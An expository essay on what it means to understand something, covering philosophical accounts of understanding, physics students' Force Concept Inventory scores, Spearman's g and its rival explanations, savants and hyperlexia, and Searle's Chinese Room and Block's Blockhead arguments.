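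Christoph Baumberger grades a person's understanding of a subject on three dimensions: how well the person grasps a theory of it, how well the theory fits the facts, and how well justified the person is in accepting the theory. To understand the subject outright, the person must do well enough on all three, and the context determines what is well enough. The students might get these scores out of 5:

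| Student | Grasp | Fit with the facts | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Ben | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Chloe | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Chloe understands motion better than the others however we weight the dimensions. Ana and Ben are harder to rank, because Ana leads 10 to 9 if we add up the scores, but Ben leads 13 to 12 if we count grasp twice. These scores are invented, but whenever understanding has more than one dimension, two people can each be ahead on a different one, and then we cannot rank them overall without deciding how much each dimension matters.

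Whether Ana or Ben understands motion better may depend on the purpose. Someone who needs an accurate statement of the second law should ask Ana, while someone who wants to know roughly how a kicked ball will slow down on grass might do better to ask Ben, since friction makes the ball behave much as if it were running out of impetus. The purpose also affects who counts as understanding motion at all. Only Chloe does if the context requires at least 3 on every dimension, but all three do if it requires at least 2.

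Alison Hills describes the grasp involved in understanding why something is so as a set of abilities. Take the fact that the car's velocity changes more than the truck's. Someone who understands why can, at least to some extent:

- follow another person's explanation of it
- explain it in their own words
- work out from the equal forces and unequal masses that the car's velocity will change more
- draw the corresponding conclusion in a similar case
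- give the right explanation when told that the car's velocity changed more
- give the corresponding explanation in a similar case

In a similar case from the Inventory, two students with masses of 95 and 77 kilograms sit facing each other in identical office chairs, and the heavier one pushes off with his feet against the other's knees. The forces on them are equal, so the lighter student's velocity changes more. Ana can follow an explanation of the collision and perhaps give one, but she may not see that it also applies to the chairs. Ben can say what will happen to the chairs but gives the wrong reason. Hills allows people to have these abilities to different extents, so her account can also leave two students unranked.

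James Woodward's account of explanation suggests grading understanding by how many what-if questions a person can answer. One such question is how a car's acceleration would have differed if the car had been twice as heavy and the force on it had been the same. It would have been half as great. The change in each question must be to one factor and must affect the outcome only through that factor. Loading the car with sandbags would be a poor test of the effect of mass if the driver also slowed down. An explanation is deeper if it lets someone answer a wider range of these questions. The philosopher Robert Nozick, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, similarly held that explaining something shows its actual connections with other things, while understanding it places it in a network of possibilities.

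Chloe can answer more of these questions correctly than Ana, whereas Ben answers many of them wrongly. But counting right answers would not work, because there are infinitely many possible masses to ask about. One student clearly understands more than another if she can answer everything the other can and more. If one can answer questions only about mass and the other only about friction, we can't tell by counting which of them understands more.

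Christoph Kelp defines maximal understanding of something as complete and perfectly connected knowledge of it. The closer a person is to this ideal, the better they understand the thing, and they understand it outright if they are close enough to do the tasks the context calls for. Ben does badly on this account because a false belief is not knowledge. Closeness to the ideal depends on both how much a person knows and how well that knowledge is connected. Ana may know more separate facts than someone who sees clearly how a few of them are related, so Kelp's account can also give conflicting rankings.

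Kareem Khalifa describes a range from minimal to ideal understanding of why something happens. Minimal understanding requires only believing an explanation that is at least approximately right. People understand better as they grasp more of the correct explanations and the relations between them, or as their grasp becomes more like scientific knowledge, which involves comparing an explanation with plausible alternatives. Their understanding is ideal when nobody could understand better. If Ana believes that the car's smaller mass explains its greater change in velocity, she minimally understands why the car's velocity changed more, even if she could not apply the explanation to anything else. Ben, who thinks the truck pushed harder, lacks even minimal understanding.

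A percentage on the Inventory doesn't show some of these differences, because two students with 60% may have missed different questions. Hake reports a dispute over whether even a high score shows that a student has a unified concept of force. Douglas Huffman and Patricia Heller raised concerns based on a factor analysis of students' answers. Halloun and Hestenes reply in *The search for conceptual coherence in FCI data* that these critics accept both the six-part analysis of the concept and the Inventory as a valid test of it.

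Factor analysis may not be able to settle the matter. It finds groups of questions that the same students tend to get right, and these groups depend on how students learn as well as on how the ideas fit together. If one teacher covered the third law and friction well and another covered neither, their students' answers on those two topics would correlate even though the ideas are distinct.

### Understanding through a false theory

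Chloe's 5 for fit with the facts is a little generous, because Newton's theory is strictly false. It fails for objects moving near the speed of light and for particles inside atoms, and physicists have replaced it. Even a student with a perfect score on the Inventory still relies on it. For a car at 30 metres per second, though, ignoring relativity causes an error of less than one part in ten trillion.

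Philosophers disagree about how much someone can get wrong about a subject and still understand it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the strictest view, on which every belief about the subject must be true, because an expert with one false belief about a minor detail would not understand her own field. Dropping truth altogether would be just as bad, because two students who contradicted each other on every point could then understand a subject equally well, and a coherent delusion caused by a drug could count as understanding real events. People also withdraw claims to understand when they discover mistakes, so a student who fails an exam may say that she only thought she understood the subject.

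Jonathan Kvanvig thinks someone can understand a subject despite having false beliefs about peripheral matters, but not about central ones. Catherine Elgin thinks this is still too strict. Copernicus was wrong that the earth travels around the sun in a circle. Kepler replaced the circle with an ellipse, and present-day astronomers, who have given up the idea of absolute space, describe how the earth and sun move relative to each other. Each theory improved people's understanding of the planets, although Copernicus's central claim was false. Elgin says the same of a seven-year-old who believes that humans descended from apes. This is not quite right, since humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not strictly an ape, but the child understands more than someone who thinks humans did not evolve.

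Duncan Pritchard's suggestion that scientists can use a simplification without believing it may work for Chloe if she has heard of relativity. It is less convincing for Elgin's child, who believes what she says, or for Newton himself, who had no better theory. A defender of Pritchard could reply that Newton also believed, correctly, that his laws matched the observations of his time very closely. But this makes Newton's understanding depend on a modest claim about observations, when his grasp of why things move as they do seems to be the impressive part.

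The answer depends partly on what people grasp when they understand something. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim distinguishes two views, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On the first, people grasp logical relations among their own beliefs. Ben would then seem to understand motion, because his beliefs support each other well. On the second, people grasp relations in the world. This counts against Ben, because a ball contains no supply of impetus for its motion to depend on. Some philosophers call a coherent but possibly false picture "subjective understanding". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is probably not a kind of understanding at all, and calling it one is like calling a false belief "subjective knowledge".

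John Greco also distinguishes what a person understands from the representation they use to understand it. A street map of Manhattan is usually a means of understanding how the streets are arranged, even though the streets are not the colours shown on the map. Newton's laws may be a similar means of understanding motion. They are not exactly true, but the car's acceleration depends on force and mass in very nearly the way they describe.

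This favours treating truth as a matter of degree, as Baumberger does. Khalifa can accept Newtonian explanations because he requires only approximate truth. Kelp could say that Chloe knows the laws are approximately correct, but this reply would not work for someone who believed they were exact.

### Is there a minimum?

Hestenes and colleagues consider students who score above about 80% on the Inventory to be Newtonian thinkers, and suggest that students below about 60% do not grasp the concepts well enough to solve problems effectively. The published averages are only weak evidence for a sharp change at 60%. The Arizona honours classes averaged 56% on the Inventory and 37% on the problem-solving test, while Wells's regular class averaged 64% and 42%. If there were a threshold at 60%, we might expect a larger difference in problem-solving scores, although class averages could hide a jump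 among individual students.

A score at the bottom of the scale does not mean a complete lack of understanding either. Someone who guesses at random will average 20%. Hake notes that students with entirely non-Newtonian ideas may score lower, because they find the wrong answers so attractive. Ben, who has thought about motion, could therefore score below someone who guesses without reading the questions.

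Among the philosophers, Khalifa sets the clearest minimum: to understand why an event happened, a person must believe at least one correct explanation of it. Ana meets this very low minimum by believing what her textbook says. Hills would also consider what Ana can do with the explanation. Baumberger and Kelp let the threshold for outright understanding vary with the context, so a driver could understand braking well enough to keep a safe distance but not well enough to design brakes.

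These views are easier to reconcile if we separate having some understanding from having enough for a particular purpose. On Hills's account, a student who can follow the explanation of the collision but cannot use it has a little understanding, and a physics teacher can still say that the student doesn't understand the third law. Where we put the lower limit still matters because it determines whether a person can begin to understand something just by believing a reliable teacher's correct explanation, or must also have some ability to use it.

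### Reasoning ability and normalized gain

Hestenes and his co-authors insist that the Inventory measures a person's beliefs and is not a test of intelligence. Even so, students who reason well might learn more from the same course. Coletta, Phillips and Steinert (2007), in *Interpreting force concept inventory scores*, compared individual students' normalized gains with their scores on the SAT, a test that American colleges use in admissions and that one study they cite treats as a measure of g. For some of the students, they also had scores on Lawson's Classroom Test of Scientific Reasoning. All of the students took interactive courses, at one university and one high school. Squaring each correlation gives the share of the variation in gains that the test score accounts for:

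| Students | Test | Correlation with normalized gain | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 292 at university | SAT | 0.46 | 21% |
| 335 in high school | SAT | 0.57 | 32% |
| 98 at university | Lawson | 0.54 | 29% |
| 199 in high school | Lawson | 0.53 | 28% |

The high-school students had taken the SAT less than six months before the course, while the university students had taken it about two to three and a half years before. Coletta and colleagues think this longer delay explains the lower SAT correlation at the university, and the similar Lawson correlations at the two schools support that explanation. They also report a correlation of 0.94, but they calculated it from the averages of groups of students with similar SAT scores. Averaging removes most of the differences between individuals, so this figure is very little evidence of how well a test score predicts one student's gain.

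SAT scores left 68% of the variation unexplained in the high school and 79% at the university. Differences between teachers cannot account for the high-school figure, because Steinert taught all 335 students. Motivation may explain some of the variation. Wells and Swackhamer thought their honours and regular classes differed much more in attitude than in intelligence or mathematical skill, and the honours classes learned more. Some of the variation is due to chance, since a student's gain depends on two test scores and luck affects both.

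The correlations also don't show that better reasoning caused the larger gains, because something else, such as an earlier physics course or a habit of working hard, could have improved both the students' SAT scores and their gains. What the students learned in the course could not have raised their SAT scores, because they took the SAT before it.

In Hake's survey, a class's normalized gain had almost no correlation with its initial score (0.02), but Coletta and Phillips (2005), in *Interpreting FCI scores*, found a significant positive correlation at three of the four universities they examined. In a later paper with Steinert, they suggest that reasoning ability explains this correlation. Strong reasoners would have learned more physics in high school, and so arrived at university with higher scores, and then also learned more in their university courses. If so, comparing the gains of two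 classes can be misleading, because a class with a gain of 0.6 may have had better teaching than one with 0.3, or students who were better at reasoning to begin with.

A smaller study gives less support to the idea that general reasoning ability matters. Semak, Dietz and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting FCI gain with a nonverbal intelligence test*, gave 70 students a test of reasoning about abstract shapes before a traditional lecture course. Men had larger gains than women on average, and once the researchers accounted for this difference, the shapes test explained only about 2% more of the variation in gains, which was not statistically significant. Lawson's test, whose questions have a scientific setting, explained about 7% more, which was statistically significant.

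Semak and colleagues studied only 70 students, so they could easily have missed a modest relation between abstract reasoning and gains. Their students also attended lectures, whereas Coletta and colleagues' students spent class time discussing ideas and working through problems. General reasoning ability may help more in classes where students have to reason. Lawson's test may also predict gains better because students who already know how to think about scientific situations have less to learn in a physics course.

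## Schoolchildren and mental tests: what g is and what it says about understanding

Tests of general reasoning predicted some of what the physics students learned, but left most of the variation unexplained. Psychologists usually interpret such tests in terms of a general factor, g. Charles Spearman found evidence for g in English schoolchildren's marks and hearing tests well before he had a theory of what it was.

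### Two English schools

In *General Intelligence*, Spearman (1904) investigated whether clever people also have sharper senses, which earlier experimenters disagreed about. He started by testing the 24 oldest children at a village school in Berkshire, one at a time, in his house. Each child judged which of two notes was higher, which of two grey cards was darker and which of two identical-looking weights was heavier. Spearman reduced the difference until the child got only about eight answers in ten right. To estimate intelligence, he had the children ranked for brightness at school, and he asked the two oldest separately to rank the others for common sense outside it.

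He then tested the sense of pitch of 33 boys at a preparatory school that trained most of its pupils for Harrow. He compared the results with their class rankings, which he adjusted for age, and with a ranking for music. Because music lessons sharpen the ear, he concentrated on the 22 boys who took them. Their results correlated as follows, with "English" covering all lessons taught in English, such as history:

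| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All 15 correlations are positive, and they shrink fairly steadily from left to right and from top to bottom. A boy's sense of pitch was more closely related to his performance in classics than in music. Spearman explained these patterns by supposing that every activity depends on one common function, but to different extents, called loadings. The correlation between two activities is then the product of their loadings. For example, loadings of 0.9 for classics and 0.7 for music would give the 0.63 in the table.

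Spearman went further and claimed that the element common to the various kinds of intelligence is exactly the one common to the senses. In the village, rankings for intelligence correlated with the sensory tests at only 0.38 on average. But measurement error makes an observed correlation smaller than the real one, so he corrected for it. He divided 0.38 by √(0.55 × 0.25), where 0.55 is how well the intelligence rankings agreed with each other and 0.25 is how well the sensory tests did. The result is about 1, a perfect correlation.

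A sample of twenty-four children is too small to support so strong a conclusion. If the sensory tests had correlated with each other at 0.35, which could easily happen by chance with so few children, the corrected figure would have been 0.87. The evidence for the positive manifold is much stronger. As Krakauer notes, psychologists have found it again across many sets of tests, populations and cultures.

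### Computing the factor

A simpler set of correlations makes the calculation easier to follow. Suppose many children take four tests, A, B, C and D, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Variance measures how widely scores spread. If we rescale each test so that its variance is 1, the four tests have a total variance of 4. We then look for the weighted sum of the tests that captures as much of this total as possible. Since the four tests all have the same correlations, they should have equal weights. Multiplying any row of the table by equal weights of 1 gives the same number:

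1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5

This number, 2.5, is the first eigenvalue of the table, the amount of variance that the best weighted sum captures. The total variance is 4, so a single score per child captures 62.5%, or nearly two-thirds, of the differences on all four tests. The other three eigenvalues are 0.5 each. If the tests were uncorrelated, no weighted sum could capture more than 1 of the 4, or 25%.

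The same calculation on Spearman's six activities gives a first eigenvalue of about 4.1, or 68% of the variance. That is more than the 40–60% that g typically accounts for, perhaps because four of the six were school subjects.

The percentage depends partly on the method, because the weighted sum includes some variance specific to single tests, while other methods estimate only the variance the tests share. If one common factor produced all the correlations of 0.5, each test would have a loading of √0.5, or about 0.71, and the factor would account for half of each test's variance. We can't determine from either kind of method what produced the correlations.

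### The same correlations without a general ability

Godfrey Thomson showed that the same table can arise without a single general ability. Suppose the mind contains 1,000 small elements, such as habits of thought, pieces of knowledge or inherited traits of the brain. People differ on every element, and someone who is strong on one is no more likely than anyone else to be strong on another. Each test draws on a random half of the elements, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths on that half.

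If each element has a variance of 1, the 500 elements in test A give it a variance of 500, and so do the 500 in test B. About half of the elements in A, or 250, will also be in B. Only these shared elements make the two scores rise and fall together, so the correlation is

250 / √(500 × 500) = 0.5

The same is true of every other pair, so the four tests again have a first eigenvalue of 2.5. *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) derives the general formula, in which the correlation between two tests is the square root of the product of the proportions of elements they draw on. A test that draws on 80% of the elements and one that draws on 20% would correlate at √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4.

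Few elements need to be common to all the tests. About one in 16 will be in all four. With ten such tests, only about one of the 1,000 elements will be in all ten, yet each pair of tests will still correlate at about 0.5 and the best weighted sum will still account for 55% of the variance.

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor*, first made the argument with dice. He let the total of a set of dice represent a boy's score on a test. Some dice counted towards more than one test, but none counted towards more than five of the ten. Thomson and his students threw 5,220 dice to produce scores for 36 imaginary boys, then applied the criterion that Spearman used to detect a general factor. A value of 1 indicates a general factor, and the dice averaged 1.04. Thomson calculated that more than a thousand boys would be needed to distinguish his arrangement from one in which some dice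 counted towards every test.

Spearman objected that Thomson had arranged the dice in advance. Thomson agreed that the arrangement was not random, but replied that it would still wrongly pass Spearman's criterion. He also warned readers not to conclude that general ability is a fiction, because the mathematics did not settle the question. His later version draws the elements at random, so it needs no special arrangement. He did not doubt that the tests were useful. According to *An intelligent Scotland*, his one-room research group in Edinburgh once distributed more than a million of them in a year.

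Tredoux thinks that Thomson brought general ability back under another name, because an element that can help with any test is a small piece of general ability, and the 1,000 elements together are a store of it. This is partly right. In the example, a person's total strength on all 1,000 elements correlates with each test at 0.71, exactly the loading that a single common factor would have. But the total is only a sum, so people could have high totals for different reasons, and there would be no single mechanism for a neuroscientist to find.

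Tredoux's other objection is harder to answer. Solving a difficult problem takes several steps in the right order, so a person cannot do it just by applying more elements at once. Something must organize the work, and Thomson's model leaves this out.

### Rival explanations

People who believe g has a single cause have suggested several candidates. Spearman thought it was "mental energy", according to Science News' *Essence of g*, and later psychologists proposed mental processing speed or a particular brain network. In support of a single cause, Krakauer cites research in which g factors from independently constructed sets of tests correlated above 0.95. Scores are also stable over time. The Psychologist reports that about half the variance in people's intelligence at around 80 was already present at 11.

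However, Thomson's sampling model could produce both results. If each test in two sets of 20 drew on a random half of the same 1,000 elements, the two sets' total scores would correlate at about 0.95. Those totals would also be stable if the elements were. *Measuring mental capacity* finds that the sampling and single-cause models are statistically indistinguishable, although they imply very different things about the brain. The evidence for sampling is mostly that it fits the correlations, and the psychologist Arthur Jensen considered it too vague to test directly.

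Mutualism offers a third explanation, in which abilities help each other grow. In *A dynamical model of general intelligence* (2006), Han van der Maas and colleagues adapted a model that ecologists use for species that benefit one another. For example, a child with a larger vocabulary can follow more explanations, and a child who reasons well can work out more words from context. In the simplest case, each ability eventually settles at its own natural limit plus a contribution from the others:

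final level of A = limit of A + 0.16 × (final levels of B, C and D)

If the four limits vary equally and are uncorrelated, and the same equation holds for B, C and D, then the final levels will correlate at 0.5, as they do in the table, and a positive manifold will have developed even though the children started with four unrelated talents.

The mutualism model, unlike the other two, predicts how children will change. Kievit and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development*, studied 785 people aged 14 to 25 and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. People who began with better vocabularies improved more at reasoning about patterns, and those who began with better reasoning gained more vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted these changes better than one based on g. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling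 Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same in 227 children aged six to eight.

These are the most informative results in the dispute, because the rival theories made different predictions. But they cover only two abilities. Nobody assigned the participants to learn words, so a good school or an attentive parent could have improved both abilities. Mutualism could also strengthen correlations that something else first produced.

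Andrew Conway and Kristóf Kovacs think g results from overlapping processes, and they explain the overlap more specifically than Thomson did. According to their process overlap theory, most mental tests need the processes that control attention, such as keeping a goal in mind while ignoring distractions. These processes act as a bottleneck, so a child who loses track of the question will get it wrong, however good her vocabulary or spatial sense. Kane, Hambrick and Conway (2005) reanalysed 14 sets of data from more than 3,100 young adults and estimated a correlation of 0.72 between working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time, and reasoning on new problems. This supports the theory, but someone who favours a single cause could argue that attention control is that cause.

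Krakauer separates psychometric g, the statistical pattern, from psychological g, a single capacity that would explain it. Proponents of all four theories accept that the pattern exists. In *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014) argue that if mutualism is correct, g is an index with no causal role, and looking for its basis in genes or the brain is useless. Similarly, a price index summarizes many prices but does not make any of them rise.

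### One child's score

Psychologists cannot derive a factor from one boy's marks, but they can give him a score on g by weighting his marks according to the loadings they found in a group. His position on the factor depends on the group. If he moved from the village school to one that admitted only outstanding pupils, he could go from above average to below average even though he had not changed.

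The score can also hide a gap in what he understands. Hernández-Orallo (2018) points out in *I.G* that someone with a high g score may still consistently fail at one particular group of tasks.

### Drawing out relations

In the 1920s Spearman proposed an account of g that comes close to a definition of understanding. He thought g was most important in tasks that require people to draw out relations, which he called eduction. For example, people draw out a relation when they see that "hot" and "cold" are opposites, and they use that relation to find something new when they work out that the opposite of "wet" is "dry". John Raven built his Progressive Matrices on this idea. Each puzzle is a grid of shapes with one missing, and the person has to work out how the shapes change along the rows and columns.

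If understanding is grasping how the parts of something relate, then a person who solves one of these puzzles has understood it. But the puzzle has very few parts, all of them visible, and solving it requires no knowledge of shapes beyond what is on the page. A person who understands the tides has to relate the moon, the earth and the water, most of which no one can see at once, and know quite a lot about each. Both require eduction, but eduction is probably not enough to understand the tides.

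Later psychologists have also defined intelligence partly as comprehension. In 1994 the *Wall Street Journal* published a statement, drafted by the sociologist Linda Gottfredson and signed by 52 professors, that describes intelligence as a broad capability for "comprehending our surroundings", or making sense of things and figuring out what to do. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, object that the statement lists examples of intelligence, such as reasoning, planning and learning quickly, rather than defining it. The statement shows that many experts consider comprehension part of intelligence, but not that a score on g measures how well someone comprehends any particular thing.

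Raymond Cattell, who studied under Spearman, divided general ability into two kinds. Fluid ability is the ability to reason about new problems, such as Raven's puzzles. Crystallized ability is the knowledge and skills a person has acquired, which vocabulary tests often measure. Fluid ability usually peaks in early adulthood and then declines, while vocabulary often keeps growing into a person's sixties. According to Cattell's investment theory, people use fluid ability to learn, and what they learn becomes crystallized ability.

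A person can use either fluid or crystallized intelligence to understand something. A retired mechanic may do worse than her apprentice on Raven's puzzles and still understand engines far better. But crystallized knowledge doesn't always involve understanding. Someone can do well on a vocabulary test by memorizing definitions, just as Ana, the hypothetical physics student, memorized Newton's laws.

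Reading gives a better test of the link, because readers have to connect the parts of a text. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2019) combined 680 studies covering more than 370,000 participants and found an average correlation of 0.38 between fluid ability and reading, or 14% shared variance. The relation was stronger for complex skills such as comprehension than for basic ones such as recognizing words, and it grew with age. As mutualism would lead us to expect, fluid ability also predicted later reading, and reading predicted later fluid ability, even after the researchers controlled for the children's starting levels.

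### When skills and understanding come apart

Most children who read aloud well also understand the text, but children with hyperlexia read words much better than they understand them. Nation, Clarke and colleagues (2006) tested the reading of 41 children with autism. The children's average accuracy in reading words and passages was within the normal range, but their comprehension was poor, and some read accurately while understanding very little. Someone who heard one of these children read a story aloud could easily conclude that the child had understood it.

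Hyperlexia separates understanding from fluent reading, but not necessarily from g, since many hyperlexic children also do badly on intelligence tests. Children who read accurately but understand texts poorly come closer to separating understanding from g. Kate Nation and Margaret Snowling compared such children with good comprehenders who did equally well on a non-verbal test of reasoning about shapes, and found that the poor comprehenders were weaker at handling the meanings of words. A fuller set of tests, including verbal ones, might have shown a difference in g as well.

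Savants have a remarkable skill that is well above their other abilities. *Inside the Mind of a Savant* (Treffert and Christensen, 2005) describes Kim Peek, who memorized thousands of books. His overall IQ was 87, a little below average, but his scores on the parts of the test ranged from superior to very low, and the psychologists who tested him concluded that the total was not a valid description of his abilities. Peek remembered far more facts than most scholars know, but he often took figurative language literally. For example, when his father asked him to lower his voice in a restaurant, he slid down in his chair.

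Some savant skills involve understanding as well as memory. Some savants with low IQs can name the day of the week for almost any date. Beate Hermelin and Neil O'Connor found that such people use regularities in the calendar. For example, 1 March and 1 November always fall on the same day of the week because they are exactly 35 weeks apart. On an ability-based account, a savant who can apply this to any year understands something about the calendar, and probably more than many people who score higher on g. The same could be true on a model-based account if the savant represents the pattern and doesn't just remember dates.

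People with Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition, have an average IQ of around 55 to 60, yet many are talkative and expressive. The neuroscientist Ursula Bellugi and her colleagues reported on a teenager with an IQ of 49 who described an elephant in rich detail but drew one as a few scattered parts. Some researchers took cases like this as proof that language can develop normally when general ability does not. Annette Karmiloff-Smith and others later found that language in Williams syndrome is weaker than it first sounds, especially when the grammar is complicated.

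Johnson and Carey (1998), in *Knowledge Enrichment and Conceptual Change in Folkbiology*, tested how much understanding accompanies the fluent speech of people with Williams syndrome. They asked ten people with the syndrome questions about living things, and compared them with children of the same verbal mental age and with younger children. The people with Williams syndrome did about as well as the children matched to them on general knowledge about animals, but only about as well as the younger children on questions that required an idea of how life and death depend on how the body works. They had learned many facts about animals but had not reorganized those facts into the theory that most children develop.

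The results suggest that low general ability may limit some kinds of understanding more than others. The study had only ten participants, and the condition affects the brain in many ways, so it is hard to be sure that general ability was responsible. But people who talk easily about what they know showed the same gap between facts and theory that philosophers describe in the student who memorizes a textbook.

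### What links g to understanding

Someone who connects g with understanding may mean that g is understanding, that g helps people acquire understanding, or that tests of g sample understanding. These claims need different evidence.

The least plausible view is that g is understanding itself. Understanding is always of something, while g is a pattern in a population's scores. A lawyer and a chemist with the same score on g can understand quite different things. The calendar savants understand the calendar better than their general scores would suggest, and the poor comprehenders understand less than their reasoning ability would suggest. A defender could say that g is a general power to understand rather than understanding itself, but that changes the claim to saying that g helps people acquire understanding.

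That version has considerable support. Fluid ability predicts later reading, and reasoning scores predicted how much physics students learned from the same teacher. The results for Williams syndrome also fit. But the support is weaker than it looks, because "g helps" suggests that g is a cause. If Thomson or van der Maas is right, a child's vocabulary, memory and many other things help her understand a story, and g is only a summary of how good they are overall. We could still use her score to predict what she will learn, but we could not raise her understanding by raising g separately from those abilities.

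Tests of g also measure some understanding. Unless she guesses or has memorized the answer, a child has to understand the word "reluctant" to choose its meaning from several options, and has to understand a puzzle to complete it. But the things she has to understand are mostly small. Most intelligence tests don't cover any subject that takes a year to learn, and they give points for right answers without checking the reasoning. The wrong options on the Force Concept Inventory match common misconceptions, so it gives better evidence of understanding in a single subject than a test of g could.

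### School and work

The best-documented evidence that g helps people achieve goals is success at school. *Intelligence and educational achievement* (Deary, Strand and colleagues, 2007) followed more than 70,000 English children who took mental tests at 11 and national exams at 16. The general factor of the tests correlated at 0.81 with a general factor of the exam results, so the two share about 66% of their variance. g accounted for 59% of the variance in mathematics results, 48% in English and 18% in art and design.

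This is a very strong correlation for a prediction made five years ahead. But an exam is in many ways another mental test. In both, pupils work alone on set questions in a limited time, so skill at taking tests could explain part of the correlation. The exams reward memory and method as well as understanding.

Work is more varied, and the correlations are lower. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, estimated that tests of general mental ability correlate with job performance at 0.51. Employers tend to hire high scorers, which narrows the range of scores and makes the correlation smaller among those hired than among all applicants, so Schmidt and Hunter raised their estimate to correct for this. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argued that such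 corrections had often been too large, and put the figure at 0.31. This lowers the share of variance in performance that the tests predict from 26% to 10%.

A correlation of 0.31 is still useful to an employer choosing among hundreds of applicants, but it is a poor guide to how any one of them will do. Most of these studies measured performance by supervisors' ratings, which reflect both how well an employee serves the employer's goals and how much the supervisor likes them.

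Gignac and Szodorai define human intelligence as a person's maximal capacity to achieve novel goals by perceiving and thinking. The word "maximal" matters because people do not always use the ability they have. Gignac and Szodorai cite a correlation of only about 0.45 between intelligence and how much people typically engage in intellectual activity. Someone with a high intelligence test score may have little interest in solving problems at work, and someone with a lower score may do a familiar job extremely well because she has understood it for twenty years.

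## Right answers without understanding: the Chinese Room, Blockhead and a test of language models

Children with hyperlexia can read a story aloud accurately while understanding little of it, but a few questions about the story will usually reveal this. In the early 1980s, the American philosophers John Searle and Ned Block each imagined a system that would answer such questions correctly. Searle's system follows a program, and Block's looks up its replies in a table. Both philosophers concluded that right answers are not enough for understanding. Their arguments now matter in practice because people give language models the same exams they give to students.

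### The Chinese Room

Searle wrote *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) in response to programs that answered questions about short stories. If a story said that a man ordered a hamburger, got one burnt to a crisp and stormed out without paying, such a program could answer that he didn't eat it, even though the story didn't say so. Some researchers said that these programs literally understood the stories. Searle used the name "strong AI" for their view that running the right program is enough for having a mind.

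Searle imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, locked in a room with a rule book in English. People pass in sheets of Chinese writing, and he follows the rules, which identify symbols only by their shape, to choose which symbols to pass back. Unknown to him, the sheets contain stories and questions, and he is passing back answers. The rules are so good that the answers look like a native speaker's. People also pass in stories and questions in English, which he answers as any English speaker would. From outside, both sets of answers look equally good, but Searle says he understands the English stories and none of the Chinese ones.

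In later work he set out the argument in steps:

1. Programs are purely formal. They specify what to do with symbols according to their shape (syntax).
2. Minds have contents. A thought about a hamburger is about something (semantics).
3. Syntax is not the same as semantics and is not enough to produce it.
4. Therefore, running a program is not enough for having a mind.

The room is meant to support the third premise, since the man has all the syntax but doesn't know what the symbols mean. Searle accepted that machines can think, because he considered the brain a machine, and he allowed that an artificial one with the same causal powers could understand too. He denied only that a program could provide those powers.

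### Two replies

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and the sheets of paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle responded by letting the man memorize the book, do all the work in his head and leave the room. Searle argued that the man would then be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This response is weaker than it looks. Once the man has memorized the book, he will say he has no idea what the Chinese story was about if asked in English, but will answer fluently if asked in Chinese. Perhaps one body now contains two systems, and the ignorance of one is no evidence about what the other understands. Searle found this absurd, because the English-speaking part knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the other part has only rules about which squiggle follows which. But the dispute is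 about whether following enough of those rules amounts to understanding. Defenders of the reply have shown that Searle cannot infer what the system understands from what the man understands, but not that the system understands anything.

Paul and Patricia Churchland argued in 1990 that the room is also a poor guide because it is so slow. They imagined someone who denies that light consists of electromagnetic waves because a person waving a magnet in a dark room produces no light. The magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but their frequency is far too low for anyone to see them. Similarly, a man leafing through a book may be doing a little of what a brain does, but millions of times too slowly for us to recognize it. If so, our reaction to the room only weakly supports the third premise, although the premise could still be true.

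According to the robot reply, a program in a robot with a camera and arms could connect its symbol for a hamburger with actual hamburgers. Searle answered that anyone who makes this reply has already given up strong AI by admitting that a program needs something besides symbols. He then imagined the man inside the robot. Some of the symbols the man receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and sees only more symbols.

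The first answer is correct, but it counts only against strong AI as Searle defined it and leaves open the possibility of a robot that understands. The second has the same weakness as his response to the systems reply, because it is about the man when the claim was about the robot.

Chen and colleagues describe a similar dispute about language models. Some philosophers think a model without a camera can refer to strawberries, because people who had seen and eaten them wrote its training texts. Others think reference requires senses and movement, or an intention to communicate, which these models lack. If the first group is right, the symbols in the Chinese Room may already be connected to hamburgers through whoever wrote the rule book.

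### Blockhead

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block considered an improved version of the idea behind the test, that conversational intelligence is just the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says. He then described a machine that has this capacity but, in his view, only the intelligence of a toaster. Other philosophers named the machine Blockhead.

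Blockhead's programmers first write down every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When the judge types an opening remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that remark, picks one and returns its second line. After the judge replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines so far and returns the fourth. It continues this way until the time is up. Block argued that any intelligence in the conversation belongs to the programmers.

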